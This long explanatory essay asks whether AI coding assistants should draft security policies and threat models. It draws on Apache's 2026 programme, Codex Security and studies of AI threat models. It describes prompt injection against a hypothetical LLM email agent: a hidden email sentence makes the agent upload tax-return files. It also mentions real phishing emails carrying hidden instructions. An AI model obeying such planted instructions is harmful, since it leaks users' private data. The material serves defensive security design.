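# Should AI coding assistants draft security policies and threat models for AI systems?

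## What do security policies and threat models do, and what is different about AI systems?

A security policy is a public file in which the people who run a software project explain how to report a vulnerability (a flaw that someone could exploit to do harm) and which reports they will accept. In a threat model, which is usually longer, they set out what the software protects, against whom, on what assumptions, and what it leaves unprotected. People used to write both by hand, though not every project had them. Now they are also drafted by coding assistants, which are AI models that read a code repository and write or change files in it. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts hundreds of open-source projects, ran a programme of such drafting in 2026. More and more of this software contains an AI model, so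 an assistant may be describing the risks of a system much like itself.

Suppose a small team publishes an open-source email agent. A language model reads the user's inbox, answers routine messages, and can run commands on the user's computer, for example to save an attachment or find a file. The team members are the project's maintainers, which means they have authority over it and are responsible for its security decisions.

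### The security policy

Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, where the security policy usually sits in a file named SECURITY.md. GitHub introduced the file in May 2019 (Termphaiboon, Kula et al., *Exploring the SECURITY.md in the Dependency Chain*, 2025), and maintainers put it in the repository's top folder or in one of two standard subfolders. GitHub's guidance suggests a section on which versions still receive security fixes and another on how to report a vulnerability. The email agent's policy might need only a few lines: version 2 gets fixes, version 1 does not, and people should report vulnerabilities to a given address instead of opening a public issue. A public report tells attackers about the flaw before anyone has fixed it.

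Many projects have had no such file. *An Empirical Study on Workflows and Security Policies in Popular GitHub Repositories* (Ayala and Garcia, 2023) found a policy in 7% of about 173,000 popular repositories, and in 17% of a smaller set drawn from the top projects in each major programming language. *An Empirical Study of Security-Policy Related Issues in Open Source Projects* (Kanaji, Reid and colleagues, 2025) examined 521 GitHub issues about the file and found that 414 were requests to create one, while only 61 were requests to revise one. The figure of 414 partly reflects bounty hunters looking for somewhere to send their reports, since 250 of the requests came through huntr.dev, a site that pays researchers for finding flaws.

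Security policies nearly always name a private channel for reporting vulnerabilities. *On Categorizing Open Source Software Security Vulnerability Reporting Mechanisms on GitHub* (Kancharoendee, Phichitphanphong et al., 2025) examined the policies of about 300 Python projects and found that 94% offered email, a GitHub advisory form or an outside platform. The paper also found that contributors to 58 repositories still filed 787 security issues in public after the project had set up a private channel. People with no formal tie to the project filed the largest share, 44%.

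Counting reporting channels doesn't show what a policy accepts as a valid report, the part that matters most here. Some maintainers require evidence. The policy of llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers, includes the sentence "Your report must include a working Proof-of-Concept". *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026), a study of how open-source projects govern AI-generated contributions, cites this requirement as a defence against fabricated reports. According to the same study, the requirement may also keep maintainers from seeing weak but useful leads. Other policies exclude whole kinds of problem, whatever the evidence. These exclusions usually come from a threat model, whether or not anyone has written it down.

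### The threat model and the fate of a bug report

In *Publish Your Threat Models!*, Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025) describe the threat model document as "the primary engineering record of the security analysis" of a design. They accept an analysis paper, an operations guide or the rules of a bug bounty, whether or not it is titled "threat model". Developers read the document to see where the design is weak, as do customers who build the software into something larger. If it shows that a component already checks its input, these customers can skip their own check, and if it shows no such check, they should add one. A mistake in the document can therefore cause a flaw in a customer's product.

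A few terms carry most of the weight, and the email agent shows how they fit together.

In a threat model, an attacker is a person or program that might try to do harm, and maintainers describe attackers by what they can do. For the email agent, the obvious attacker is a stranger who can send the user a message but cannot log in to the user's computer. A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. The email agent has one where a stranger's message reaches the model and another where the model passes a command to the operating system. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft for people who write web standards, recommends sketching the flow of data first and then adding the boundaries. If the sketch has no boundaries, the group should ask whether everything in it has the same privileges or whether something is missing.

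A disclaimed property is a protection that the document says the system does not provide. The team might write: "The agent does not prevent the model from following instructions that appear in an email." An exclusion is a statement that a named kind of problem does not count as a vulnerability in this project: "We do not accept reports that the model followed an instruction in an email." The two often appear together, but the disclaimer is for users, who need to arrange some other protection, and the exclusion is for researchers, who might otherwise report the problem.

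Triage is deciding whether a report describes a vulnerability, an ordinary bug or neither. Suppose a researcher sends the user an email with a sentence buried in it that tells the agent to upload the folder of tax returns to a web address. The agent does it, and the researcher reports this to the maintainers. If the threat model contains the line "Someone who can only send email must not be able to cause a command to run", the attack violates it and the report describes a vulnerability. The maintainers fix the flaw in private, release a new version and publish an advisory telling users to update. If the threat model instead contains the disclaimer and the exclusion, along with an assumption that users run the agent in an isolated environment with no private files in it, the maintainers close the report, probably within minutes, and don't warn anyone.

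The code and the loss of the tax returns are the same in both cases. Either document could be honest, since plenty of respectable software leaves some protection to the user. Kohnfelder and Shostack write that a threat model can show the limits of what the designers were aiming for, such as not defending against an attacker with physical access to the machine or an administrator who turns against the organisation. But excluding a threat doesn't make anyone safer. According to the W3C guide, groups should record an out-of-scope issue as a scoping decision, not as a response to the threat. The guide also treats each assumption as a possible source of threats. For the email agent, that means asking what happens to a user who never read the part about isolation.

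### Four questions and a checklist

Most modern threat modelling follows four questions that Adam Shostack, a security consultant formerly at Microsoft, refined between 2006 and 2014. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains why each question is worded as it is.

A diagram usually answers the question "What are we working on?", and a whiteboard sketch is enough. For the email agent, the diagram would show the mail server, the model, the command runner, the user's files and the trust boundaries between them.

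The question "What can go wrong?" is deliberately plain so that people without security training can join in. Teams that want more structure often use STRIDE, a checklist of six threat types that came from work at Microsoft in the late 1990s.

| Threat type | Meaning | In the email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as someone else | A stranger forges the address of the user's manager |
| Tampering | Altering data without permission | Another program on the computer edits the agent's saved settings |
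| Repudiation | Denying an action when no record can settle the matter | The agent deletes a file and no log shows which email led to it |
| Information disclosure | Exposing data to the wrong person | The agent forwards a private document to a stranger |
| Denial of service | Making the system unusable | A flood of long messages uses up the user's paid access to the model |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one should not have | Text in an email causes a command to run that its sender had no right to run |

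A team can answer "What are we going to do about it?" in any of the ways Shostack lists, which are mitigating, eliminating, accepting and transferring the risk. The team could eliminate the danger in the last row by removing the agent's ability to run commands, mitigate it by having the user approve each command, transfer it by telling users to isolate the agent, or accept it. Disclaimed properties and exclusions mostly record risks that a team has accepted or transferred, so somebody has to make that choice before those statements can be true.

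According to Shostack, the question "Did we do a good job?" began as a fairly mechanical check of whether the team had a diagram, found threats, filed tickets and fixed the problems. It later widened to cover whether the work was effective and worth the time. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a short statement by a group of practitioners, uses "a good enough job" instead. Shostack is wary of that wording because nobody quite knows what "good enough" would be.

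Early versions of the questions asked "what are *you* working on". Shostack changed "you" to "we" because the first form made security something that a consultant does to a team. When a coding assistant takes part, it is less clear who "we" are. An assistant can propose what to do about a threat, but answering the third question means making a commitment that the maintainers will keep or break.

### What a language model changes

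All of this applies to ordinary software. A language model brings two further difficulties, and the email agent has both.

One difference is that the model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel. The team writes a prompt such as "summarise new mail and deal with routine requests", the program adds the text of the messages, and the model receives it all as one stretch of text. A message may contain text that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. This is called prompt injection, and it can happen with any material the model reads. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares it to the old telephone network, which carried control tones on the same line as voices, so callers could whistle commands to the switches. AT&T ended that by moving the commands to a separate channel.

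No one has managed the equivalent for language models. Prompt injection is usually compared with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into, say, a web form. Programmers can stop SQL injection completely by passing the typed text to the database in a way that prevents it from being run as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that the comparison is dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection has a similar cure. A model only predicts the next token, a small piece of text, and has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged helper that an outsider can trick into misusing its privileges, and expects the risk to remain however well developers train the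 model. The threat to the email agent is already real. In October 2026 Mascellino reported, in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, that the security company Barracuda had found fraudulent emails with hidden instructions aimed at AI assistants.

The other difficulty is that reviewers cannot tell how the system will behave by reading its code. In a conventional mail program, a reviewer can find the function that launches commands, trace every path to it, and conclude that a stranger's message never reaches it. In the email agent, the path runs through the model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read as rules. Often the repository contains only a call to a model on another company's servers. Reviewers therefore have to rely on tests, which can estimate how often the system fails but cannot establish that it never will.

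Models now resist most malicious instructions planted in third-party content. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted them 99.79% of the time in the company's own automated tests, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. A harder test used 1,810 attacks chosen from competitions run by the company Gray Swan. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, against 27.0% for the earlier model. This second result probably matters more for the email agent, because an attacker can easily send 15 emails. After some 6,000 attempts to hijack an AI assistant failed in a public challenge, the developer and writer Simon Willison (2026) granted that training had made such attacks much harder, but still advised against any deployment where one success could do irreversible damage.

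A threat model for an AI system can include firm promises about the ordinary code around the model. David C recommends putting the protection in that code, and passes on a simple rule that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under that rule, the email agent would lose its power to run commands whenever it opened a stranger's message, and a reviewer could confirm this by reading the code. For attacks that the model itself must resist, the threat model can include the model's test results or disclaim protection. Deciding which threats belong in which category takes judgement, and the code contains only part of the information needed.

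### Three jobs for a coding assistant

"Drafting" a threat model can mean at least three different jobs.

The assistant can write up decisions that people have already made. Suppose the email agent's maintainers have agreed that strangers must not be able to trigger commands and that attackers with a login on the user's machine are out of scope. The assistant turns their notes into a document. It may misstate something, but the maintainers know what they decided and can spot the error.

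The assistant can infer a threat model from the code. This is harder, and Kohnfelder and Shostack doubt that anyone, human or machine, can do it completely, because some choices may have left no record and operating procedures are not in the code. Suppose the assistant sees that the email agent runs commands without asking the user. The code may not show whether the team intended this because they expect users to isolate the agent, or forgot to add an approval step. If the assistant then writes "Users are expected to run the agent in an isolated environment", it presents what may be an oversight as a design assumption, in a sentence that looks just like the true ones around it. Experiments are needed to measure how often current models make this kind of mistake.

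The assistant can also decide what is out of scope, which takes authority as well as accuracy. A policy that excludes prompt injection commits the project to rejecting a class of reports and leaves users with the risk. Even a perfect reading of the code would not give the assistant the authority to make that decision.

Whether coding assistants should draft these documents may therefore depend on the job. In practice, the three jobs are hard to separate. A maintainer who asks for a SECURITY.md file in one short request has probably asked for all three, and the finished file can contain a decision from last month's meeting, a guess based on the code, and an exclusion that nobody chose, all in consecutive lines.

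## How does a coding assistant draft a threat model?

In its 2026 programme, the Apache Software Foundation kept a coding assistant's guesses separate from the maintainers' decisions. The assistant read a project's code, documentation and past security advisories, filled in a fixed template, labelled each claim with its origin, and turned its guesses into numbered questions. The maintainers answered the questions, and the foundation's security team checked the resulting threat model. An AI scanner then used it while searching the code for vulnerabilities.

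### Why Apache wanted the documents

The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) traces the programme to two developments. Alpha-Omega, which funds security work on open-source software, scanned two Apache projects with Anthropic's Mythos, and Apache's security team found the results specific and well reasoned. Strangers were also sending open-source projects more and more AI-generated vulnerability reports, and volunteers were losing time picking out the useful ones. The foundation decided that if such analysis was coming anyway, it should run the scans itself and give the scanner enough background on each project.

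Another Apache team, which had been auditing code with language models since early 2026, had already found that notes on a project's architecture, security posture and deployment "drastically reduced" false positives, though it published no count. Without such notes, a scanner is likely to report intended behaviour as a flaw. In its general guidance, the Apache Software Foundation gives the example of a project whose maintainers expect administrators to be able to run any code. If nobody has written that down, every scan may report it again as a vulnerability.

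The security team therefore invited projects to work through a threat model before the scan. Seventy-five project management committees, the groups of maintainers that govern Apache's projects, signed up more than 180 repositories.

### Reading the project and labelling the claims

The security team produced the drafts using a skill, a set of written instructions that a coding assistant loads for a particular job. Alpha-Omega contributed the skill, which comes with a rubric, called the Scovetta rubric in some of the drafts, that gives a fixed list of sections to fill in.

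The assistant starts by reading the project's documentation and code. A pull request (a proposed change to a repository) for APISIX, which routes and filters web traffic, lists the sources for one draft. They include the administration guide, the documentation for plugin developers and a file from the dashboard's code. The pull request came from the account of Jarek Potiuk, a member of Apache's security team (potiuk, 2026).

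For Unomi, which collects data about website visitors, the assistant also read the published vulnerability advisories. Unomi accepts events from visitors' browsers without a login. It also evaluates small expressions that administrators write, for example to sort visitors into groups. In past vulnerabilities, public input had reached the code that evaluates these expressions, which let outsiders run their own code. Because of these advisories, the draft treats the public entry point as the main trust boundary. As potiuk explained to Unomi's maintainers, an administrator who writes a powerful expression is using a feature, and a vulnerability report is valid only when public input can reach the code that evaluates expressions.

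Each claim then gets a provenance tag. "Documented" means the claim comes from the project's own documents, repository or advisories. "Inferred" means the assistant derived it from the code's structure or general knowledge, and no maintainer has confirmed it. "Maintainer" means a member of the project's committee has confirmed it.

About two-thirds of the claims in the first Unomi draft were inferred. The table below compares Unomi with four other projects. The figures for Unomi and APISIX come from their pull requests. Those for Jackrabbit Oak, a content storage library, come from potiuk's draft, and those for the wiki software JSPWiki come from a pull request that Altheim (2026) quoted on the project's mailing list. The figures for JMeter, a load-testing program, come from Apache JMeter's *docs* (2026), the commit that added its threat model and credits Claude Opus 4.8 as co-author.

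| Project | Stage | Documented | Inferred | Maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unomi | First draft | about 16 | about 30 | 0 |
| Jackrabbit Oak | First draft | 35 | 28 | 0 |
| JSPWiki | First draft | about 40 | about 27 | 1 |
| JMeter | After review | about 10 | about 6 | about 20 |
| APISIX | After review | about 70 | 0 | 28 |

Every inferred claim has a matching question at the end of the document. A maintainer's answer either changes the tag to "maintainer" or corrects the claim. The JSPWiki draft had 37 questions in six groups, and Potiuk advised reviewers to start with them. Answering them is a lot of work for volunteers, though probably less than writing the document themselves.

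Some of the questions concern intentions, such as whether Unomi's maintainers regard powerful expressions as legitimate for administrators, and can't be answered from the code. But the assistant could have looked up some of the other answers. For example, the Unomi draft left the names and default values of several security settings for the maintainers to confirm against the project's own configuration guide. GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot (2026), also found that the draft gave the wrong major version for the main branch and listed a top-level folder that does not exist, errors that a closer look at the repository would have prevented. An "inferred" tag may therefore mean that only the maintainers know the answer, or just that the assistant didn't check.

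### The rubric

JMeter's threat model is an example of the full rubric in use, including the maintainers' corrections. JMeter tests how a system handles heavy use by sending it large amounts of traffic. The user writes a test plan, which may contain code, and JMeter runs it.

The header names the software version the document covers, so that triagers judge a report about an old release by the threat model that applied at the time. The next sections set out the intended use, the people involved and how much the project trusts each of them, the components, and what is out of scope. The trust boundaries follow. In JMeter, the network port of a remote engine is a trust boundary. A remote engine is a copy of JMeter on another machine that runs commands from a controller, and an outsider who could send it commands could run code there. The test plan is not a trust boundary, because the user has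 chosen to run it.

The next part of the rubric covers assumptions about the environment, settings, inputs and attackers. Settings need particular care because a maintainer could excuse almost any flaw by blaming the user's configuration. To prevent this, the Unomi draft says that if a protection is off when the software ships, or uses a default password, a report about that default is valid unless the maintainers have documented that users must change it. JMeter does well here because its remote engines require encrypted connections and proof of identity from both sides, and an engine will not start until the operator has created the keys or deliberately switched the protection off.

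The threat model then lists the protections that the project promises and the ones it disclaims. For each promise, it gives the severity of a violation and a symptom that would reveal one. The disclaimers include "false friends", features that users might mistake for protections. JMeter's example is opening a test plan to inspect it, which looks like a safe preview but can sometimes run code.

The remaining sections cover users' duties, common misuse, recurring false alarms, events that should lead to a revision, possible outcomes of triage, and open questions.

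The rubric can also add content to the threat model. In the draft for Jackrabbit Oak, potiuk included a line that excludes build and release practices, such as signing, from the model "per the SKILL". This exclusion came from the assistant's instructions. The line has no provenance tag and doesn't link the exclusion to Oak's code, documents or maintainers.

### From a bug report to an outcome

Under the rubric, triagers must give every report one outcome from a fixed list. The main outcomes are below, with examples from JMeter.

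| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | An attacker covered by the model breaks a promised protection | An outsider runs code on a remote engine that has its default protections on |
| VALID-HARDENING | No promise is broken, but the software should be safer | JMeter should give a louder warning when a user opens a test plan |
| OUT-OF-MODEL | The attack depends on something the model excludes | An outsider reaches an engine after its operator turned encryption off |
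| BY-DESIGN | The report concerns a disclaimed protection | A test plan runs the code it contains |
| KNOWN-NON-FINDING | The report matches a listed false alarm | A scanner flags a sample password in a line that JMeter ignores |
| MODEL-GAP | The report fits none of the others | The maintainers have to revise the threat model |

An OUT-OF-MODEL outcome also needs a reason, such as a trusted input, an excluded attacker or an unsupported component. The reasons vary a little between projects. For example, JMeter's maintainers distinguished a changed setting from a changed build, because an operator can turn off encryption without rebuilding the software.

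A report may fit several outcomes, so the order of the checks matters. Apache Magpie (2026), the threat model of a framework for AI agents, specifies that order, and the first match determines the outcome. The triager first compares the report with the list of known false alarms, then checks for unsupported components, unsupported settings, and failures in other people's software that the project used as documented. The triager next checks whether the attack requires control of a trusted input or an ability that the threat model assumes attackers lack, and then whether the report concerns a disclaimed protection. The triager checks whether the attack breaks a promise only after these steps. If nothing matches, the outcome is MODEL-GAP and the report goes to the maintainers.

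All the grounds for closing a report therefore come before the check for a broken promise, so an exclusion that is slightly too broad can override a clear promise. This could happen with JMeter's document. Its maintainers make one promise about opening a test plan, that the file will not cause JMeter to run code from outside its own distribution, but they admit that the software doesn't yet enforce it. They also list the missing enforcement among the disclaimers. Under Magpie's order, a triager would reach the disclaimer first and could close the report. JMeter's table has no order, and the maintainers call such a report valid in a note elsewhere in the document.

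The Magpie project looked for this kind of mistake by running about 40 of its past issues, code changes and scanner alerts through the draft blind. Three of the draft's claims would have led maintainers to close reports of problems that the project had actually fixed. One listed some development tools as unsupported, although the project had fixed a flaw in them. Apache Magpie records that the maintainers narrowed all three claims, and two more after further review.

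Magpie's main safeguard against a drafter's guesses is that only a documented or maintainer claim can close a report, never an inferred one. If a report matches an inferred exclusion, the triager must pass it to the maintainers, who decide whether the exclusion is real. Magpie also has an "assumption" tag for cautious defaults that no maintainer has approved. Under the strict policy the project chose, assumptions can't close reports either.

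The Oak draft was worded less well. Its list of exclusions begins by stating that reports requiring any of them "will be closed", even though the assistant inferred several of the entries. The draft was still awaiting review, so this may have done no harm, but a committee that merged it without answering the questions would have turned the assistant's guesses into policy.

Apache Groovy, a programming language, has a more forgiving arrangement. The exclusions in its *Threat Model* are only defaults, and the maintainers assess each report before closing it, in case a developer who followed the documented advice would still be vulnerable. But its "maintainer" tag is weaker than JMeter's. Many of JMeter's tags name the person who confirmed the claim and give the date. Groovy's tag means that the committee approved the document as a whole, so a reader can't tell whether anyone considered a particular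 sentence.

None of these rules protects against a documented claim that is out of date, because the "documented" tag records only where a claim came from. JMeter's existing security page recommended isolating remote engines with a Java feature called the Security Manager. During the review, a maintainer pointed out that recent versions of Java have removed it.

### How maintainers received the drafts

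When JSPWiki's draft security model appeared in May 2026, Altheim asked on the project's mailing list whether it was really "written by an AI and whose target audience are AIs". Juan Pablo Santos Rodríguez replied for the project that the security team had asked every committee whether it wanted a scan. He explained that a scan needed a security model so that the AI could look for actual security concerns, and that the team had offered to generate a draft for the maintainers to discuss and polish before merging. He described the draft as "AI giving us a head start". Altheim called the proposal potentially important.

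Other maintainers reviewed specific claims. For Nutch, a web crawler, lewismc thought that a promise never to execute fetched content needed more thought because of past vulnerabilities in Tika, a separate program that extracts text from files. JMeter's reviewers replaced the draft's account of which network addresses a remote engine listens on, and warned that the port may be open on every network the machine is connected to. They also checked how JMeter loads test plans, which made the review useful for JMeter itself as well as for the document. The code first forbids a file from creating any type of object, then permits all of them in the next step, and a note in the code about fixing this was 12 years old.

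The foundation has published no error rate for the drafts. The closest evidence is the APISIX review, in which the committee's chair, Ming Wen, answered all 28 questions about the assistant's inferred claims and confirmed 27 of the claims. The remaining question, about how the dashboard stores an administrator's key, led to a proposed change in the dashboard's code. This is a high rate of agreement, but it comes from one project and one reviewer, who answered everything on the same day. Nobody has reported a comparable check of the 70 or so documented claims, or of threats that the draft left out.

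### The file chain and the scan

A scanner can use a threat model only if it finds the file, so Apache's projects link to it through a chain of three files. The chain starts with AGENTS.md, which contains notes for coding assistants that work in the repository. JMeter's AGENTS.md has a single line, which points to SECURITY.md. SECURITY.md tells people to report vulnerabilities privately to Apache's security address and links to THREAT_MODEL.md. potiuk described the chain as "mechanically discoverable", meaning that a scanner can follow it without help from a person.

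The projects differed on when to set up the chain. For JSPWiki, Potiuk put "draft" in the file's name and proposed adding the chain after the committee had approved the text. The Unomi pull request contained all three files from the start. If the committee had merged it unread, scanners would have found about 30 unconfirmed inferences, still tagged as such, where they look for the project's position. JMeter served human readers less well, because its official security page didn't link to the new document. A maintainer planned to add the link later.

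Apache's security team checked that each threat model was correct and applied to the code as written before it reached the scanner. Over three days in August 2026, the security and tooling teams scanned 230 repositories using Claude Mythos 5 in parallel sessions of Claude Code. They had access to the model through Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme that gives selected organisations its most capable models for security research. Each finding went privately to the relevant project with a drafted patch.

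According to the Apache Software Foundation, a scan with a reviewed threat model cost about a fifth less than a scan without one, because the model did less work rediscovering design decisions that the project had already documented. The foundation also reports few false positives but gives no number. It says some findings still concerned issues the threat models had covered, and it plans extra reviews to filter these out.

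These are all the foundation's own figures, and Anthropic donated the capacity for the scans. The foundation doesn't explain how it made the cost comparison, for example whether it scanned the same repositories both ways. It also doesn't explain why it scanned 230 repositories when the committees had signed up with "more than 180". The saving is plausible, but it doesn't show that the threat models were right, because mistakenly excluding code also makes a scan cheaper.

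### Codex Security

OpenAI's scanner, Codex Security, also begins with an AI-written threat model, but uses it mainly as a working note for the scanner and the team. When a user sets up a scan, the tool analyses the repository and describes what the system does, what it trusts and where it is most exposed. According to OpenAI, it then searches for vulnerabilities with this description as context and ranks them by likely effect. The description can be very short. OpenAI's *Improving the threat model* gives a four-sentence example that covers an interface for changing accounts, its inputs, the internal services it relies on, and the parts to review first. The example has no list of triage outcomes because it is meant to guide a scan, not to judge reports from outsiders.

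Users can edit the threat model, and later scans use the new version. OpenAI recommends editing it first when the findings "feel off" or miss the areas the team cares about. Some users paste the threat model into a conversation with Codex, improve it there, and paste it back. But OpenAI doesn't describe anything like Apache's round of questions, so a wrong guess may last until someone notices its effects. False alarms are easy to notice, but if the assistant wrongly describes an input as trusted, a real vulnerability may never appear in the results.

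The tool's instructions, as published in skills.sh's *threat-model*, a public listing of the Codex Security skill, include some precautions. The assistant reuses a stored threat model only if the repository and version match, and leaves a user-supplied model unchanged unless the user asks for a revision. It must also keep hypotheses separate from findings. A project's SECURITY.md or AGENTS.md can replace a generated model if it is specific enough, so the files that Apache's projects wrote for another scanner could also guide this tool. The assistant must treat the contents of any such file as material to analyse and may not let them change its procedure.

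A related Codex skill, *security-threat-model* on skills.sh, is closer to Apache's tags. It requires the assistant to support every claim about the architecture with evidence from the repository and to state its assumptions. If the user hasn't supplied the details, it also allows the assistant to infer the intended use, how the software is deployed and whether it is exposed to the internet.

OpenAI reports that false positives fell by more than half across all repositories during Codex Security's trial period, but it doesn't separate the effect of the threat models from that of other improvements. The tool can also revise a threat model by itself. When a user changes how critical a finding is, it can use that change as evidence of what matters in the system and adjust the model for later scans. This should help when the user is right, but if a hurried user marks a real problem as minor, the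 mistake can carry over into the next scan.

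## How good are AI-written threat models?

There is no published error rate for Apache's or OpenAI's drafts, so the best evidence comes from controlled studies of other AI tools. Their results vary widely. In one study a tool anticipated 65 of 70 known flaws, but in another the tools did poorly at finding threats that experts had found. Nearly all of these studies used models much weaker than the best available in December 2026, and some of the low scores come from how the researchers marked the answers.

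### How researchers measure quality

Standard tests for this work are recent. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Appsec Roundup* (2025) reported the launch of TM-Bench in March 2025. Its creator, Matthew Adams, billed it as the world's first benchmark for threat modelling by language models. Most studies compare the AI's list of threats with an answer key, usually written by experts. Precision is the share of the AI's threats that appear in the key. Recall is the share of the key's threats that the AI found.

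Suppose two security engineers study the email agent for a day and agree on ten threats. A coding assistant reads the same repository and lists 12 threats, six of which are on the engineers' list. Its precision is 6 out of 12, or 50%, and its recall is 6 out of 10, or 60%. If the assistant had listed 40 threats and matched nine, its recall would be 90%, but its precision would be only 22.5%, and someone would have to read 31 entries that aren't on the engineers' list. Many studies also report an F1 score, which is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum. It is about 55% for the short list and 36% for the long one.

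In the APISIX review, 27 of 28 inferred claims were confirmed, which gives a precision of 96% for those claims but no figure for recall.

These calculations assume that the answer key is right and complete. Suppose the engineers overlooked two real threats that the assistant listed, such as another program editing the agent's saved settings. The key should then have 12 threats, and the assistant found eight of them, so its precision and recall both rise to 67%.

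Experts do overlook threats. *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, a 2019 industrial case study, compared two expert teams using different versions of STRIDE. One team listed 27 threats and the other 13. The researchers found no incorrect threats on either list, but they judged 15 of the 27 too vague to assess. The team with the shorter list found eight high-priority threats, only four of which the other team found. If the longer list had been the answer key, the other four high-priority threats would have counted as mistakes.

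There is no firm figure for human performance either. Mbaka and Tuma (2022) noted in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* that earlier experiments on people had been inconclusive on some measures. A low score for an AI tool is therefore hard to interpret unless people did the same task under the same conditions.

Precision and recall also don't directly measure usefulness, because a threat can match the answer key and still be useless. In *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues examined what AI tools wrote about a face recognition system. One tool listed "log all successful and failed authentication attempts" as a threat, although it is a countermeasure. ChatGPT warned of repeated guessing and recommended limiting the number of attempts, which the researchers classed as mindless repetition of common security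 knowledge. They suggest that a useful description should identify the design flaw, propose a fix, argue why the threat matters, and fit the system.

### Comparisons with experts

The broadest comparison with people is *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025). It compares 56 threat models from six AI tools, covering two applications that use biometric authentication, with four baselines representing the work of novices and experts. Software matched the threats by converting each description into numbers and measuring how close the meanings were.

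The AI-written threats were somewhat similar to the human ones, but the tools' relative performance was low, especially at finding the threats that experts had found. How the developers had written the prompts explained about as much of the difference between tools as the models' reasoning ability did. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the low scores are weak evidence about current ones. The finding about prompts may hold for longer, because even a strong model can answer a vague request poorly.

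Grofsky (2025) reports a more favourable comparison for AegisShield, a tool that sends prompts to OpenAI's models and adds information from public vulnerability databases. Grofsky compared more than 8,000 threats generated by the tool with 243 expert-written threats from 15 case studies. The tool's descriptions were easier to read than the experts' and, by a statistical test, close to them in meaning.

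This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The tool produced more than 500 threats per case study, against about 16 from the experts, and with that many attempts some close matches are likely. Similarity in meaning also doesn't show that a threat applies to the system. Grofsky reports an 85.4% success rate in linking the tool's threats to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that attackers use, but a tool can link a threat to the wrong entry. AegisShield's models are also at least a year old.

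Two studies of 5G mobile networks tested a narrower skill, sorting threats into the six STRIDE types. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2025), in *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security*, gave six threats to Sonar, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok-2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A threat can belong to several types, so each model made 36 yes-or-no decisions. The models averaged 63% accuracy with no examples or internet access, and 71% with both. The best model scored 72% overall.

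Those numbers are worse than they look. Only 14 of the 36 correct answers are "yes", so always answering "no" would be 61% accurate. Always answering "yes" would give an F1 score of 56%, above the models' average of 52% without examples or internet access.

But the test is partly at fault. In one threat, an attacker impersonates the part of a 5G network that registers phones. Every model classified this as spoofing, which STRIDE defines as posing as someone else. They all lost a mark because the answer key is written from the phone user's perspective and lists only information disclosure. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy say that the models took the wrong perspective, but they also acknowledge that their key may not be the only valid one. Here the models' answer seems at least as good.

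The models also received only the name of each threat. For eavesdropping on one of the network's internal connections, almost all of them answered "information disclosure", while the answer key adds spoofing and tampering because an attacker could replay the captured traffic. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy count this as a failure to consider second-order threats, the further attacks that a first one makes possible. Their criticism is reasonable, though a model that knew how the connection was protected would have had a better chance. The improvement from examples is doubtful too. One example was nearly the same as one of the six test threats and had the same answer. When the models saw that example without internet access, all of them got the matching threat completely right.

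In May 2026, *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, by Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, tested eight small open models on the same six threats, this time with descriptions. The 52 configurations varied the prompt, its format and the method for selecting each word of the answer. When each model gave one answer per threat, the best F1 score was 68.75%, from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It found 11 of the 14 correct types and added seven wrong ones. Extra training on telecommunications or security texts didn't reliably help. Some of the smallest models gave unusable answers, such as computer code or types that aren't in STRIDE.

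The study attributes these results to "fundamental limitations of current LLMs", but its largest models had 8 billion parameters and were already old. They are much less capable than the models behind current coding assistants, so the results can't support such a broad conclusion. Sorting threats into categories is also only a small part of drafting a threat model. If a document describes a real attack under the wrong STRIDE heading, the maintainers can still fix the flaw.

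### Tests on whole systems

Two studies from 2026 come closer to what a coding assistant does for a project. *THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at Amazon that reads a repository and writes a threat model in stages. The system lists threats, breaks each one into an attack tree (a diagram of the steps an attacker would take), links those steps to ATT&CK techniques, and suggests fixes. The researchers ran it on seven sample applications with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025. They also gave the same model the whole job in a single request.

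A panel of three AI raters scored every item without an answer key, and an AI checker could lower the scores but not raise them. On the panel's scale, 0.5 means acceptable and 0.75 means good. Matches to ATT&CK were marked right or wrong.

| Measure | ThreatForest's stages | Single request |
|---|---|---|
| Threat descriptions | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Attack trees | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Matches to ATT&CK techniques | 0.29 | 0.63 |
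| Suggested fixes | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Attack steps per application | about 240 | 87 |
| Average cost per application | $7.78 | $1.33 |

The drafts were acceptable on average, and the simpler method often produced better individual items. The staged system's main advantage was covering more attack steps. It scored very low on ATT&CK matches because a small text-matching program chose the techniques. When Claude chose them instead, the score more than doubled. The staged system attached a technique to almost every step but was right only 29% of the time, so AegisShield's 85.4% is hard to read as a measure of accuracy.

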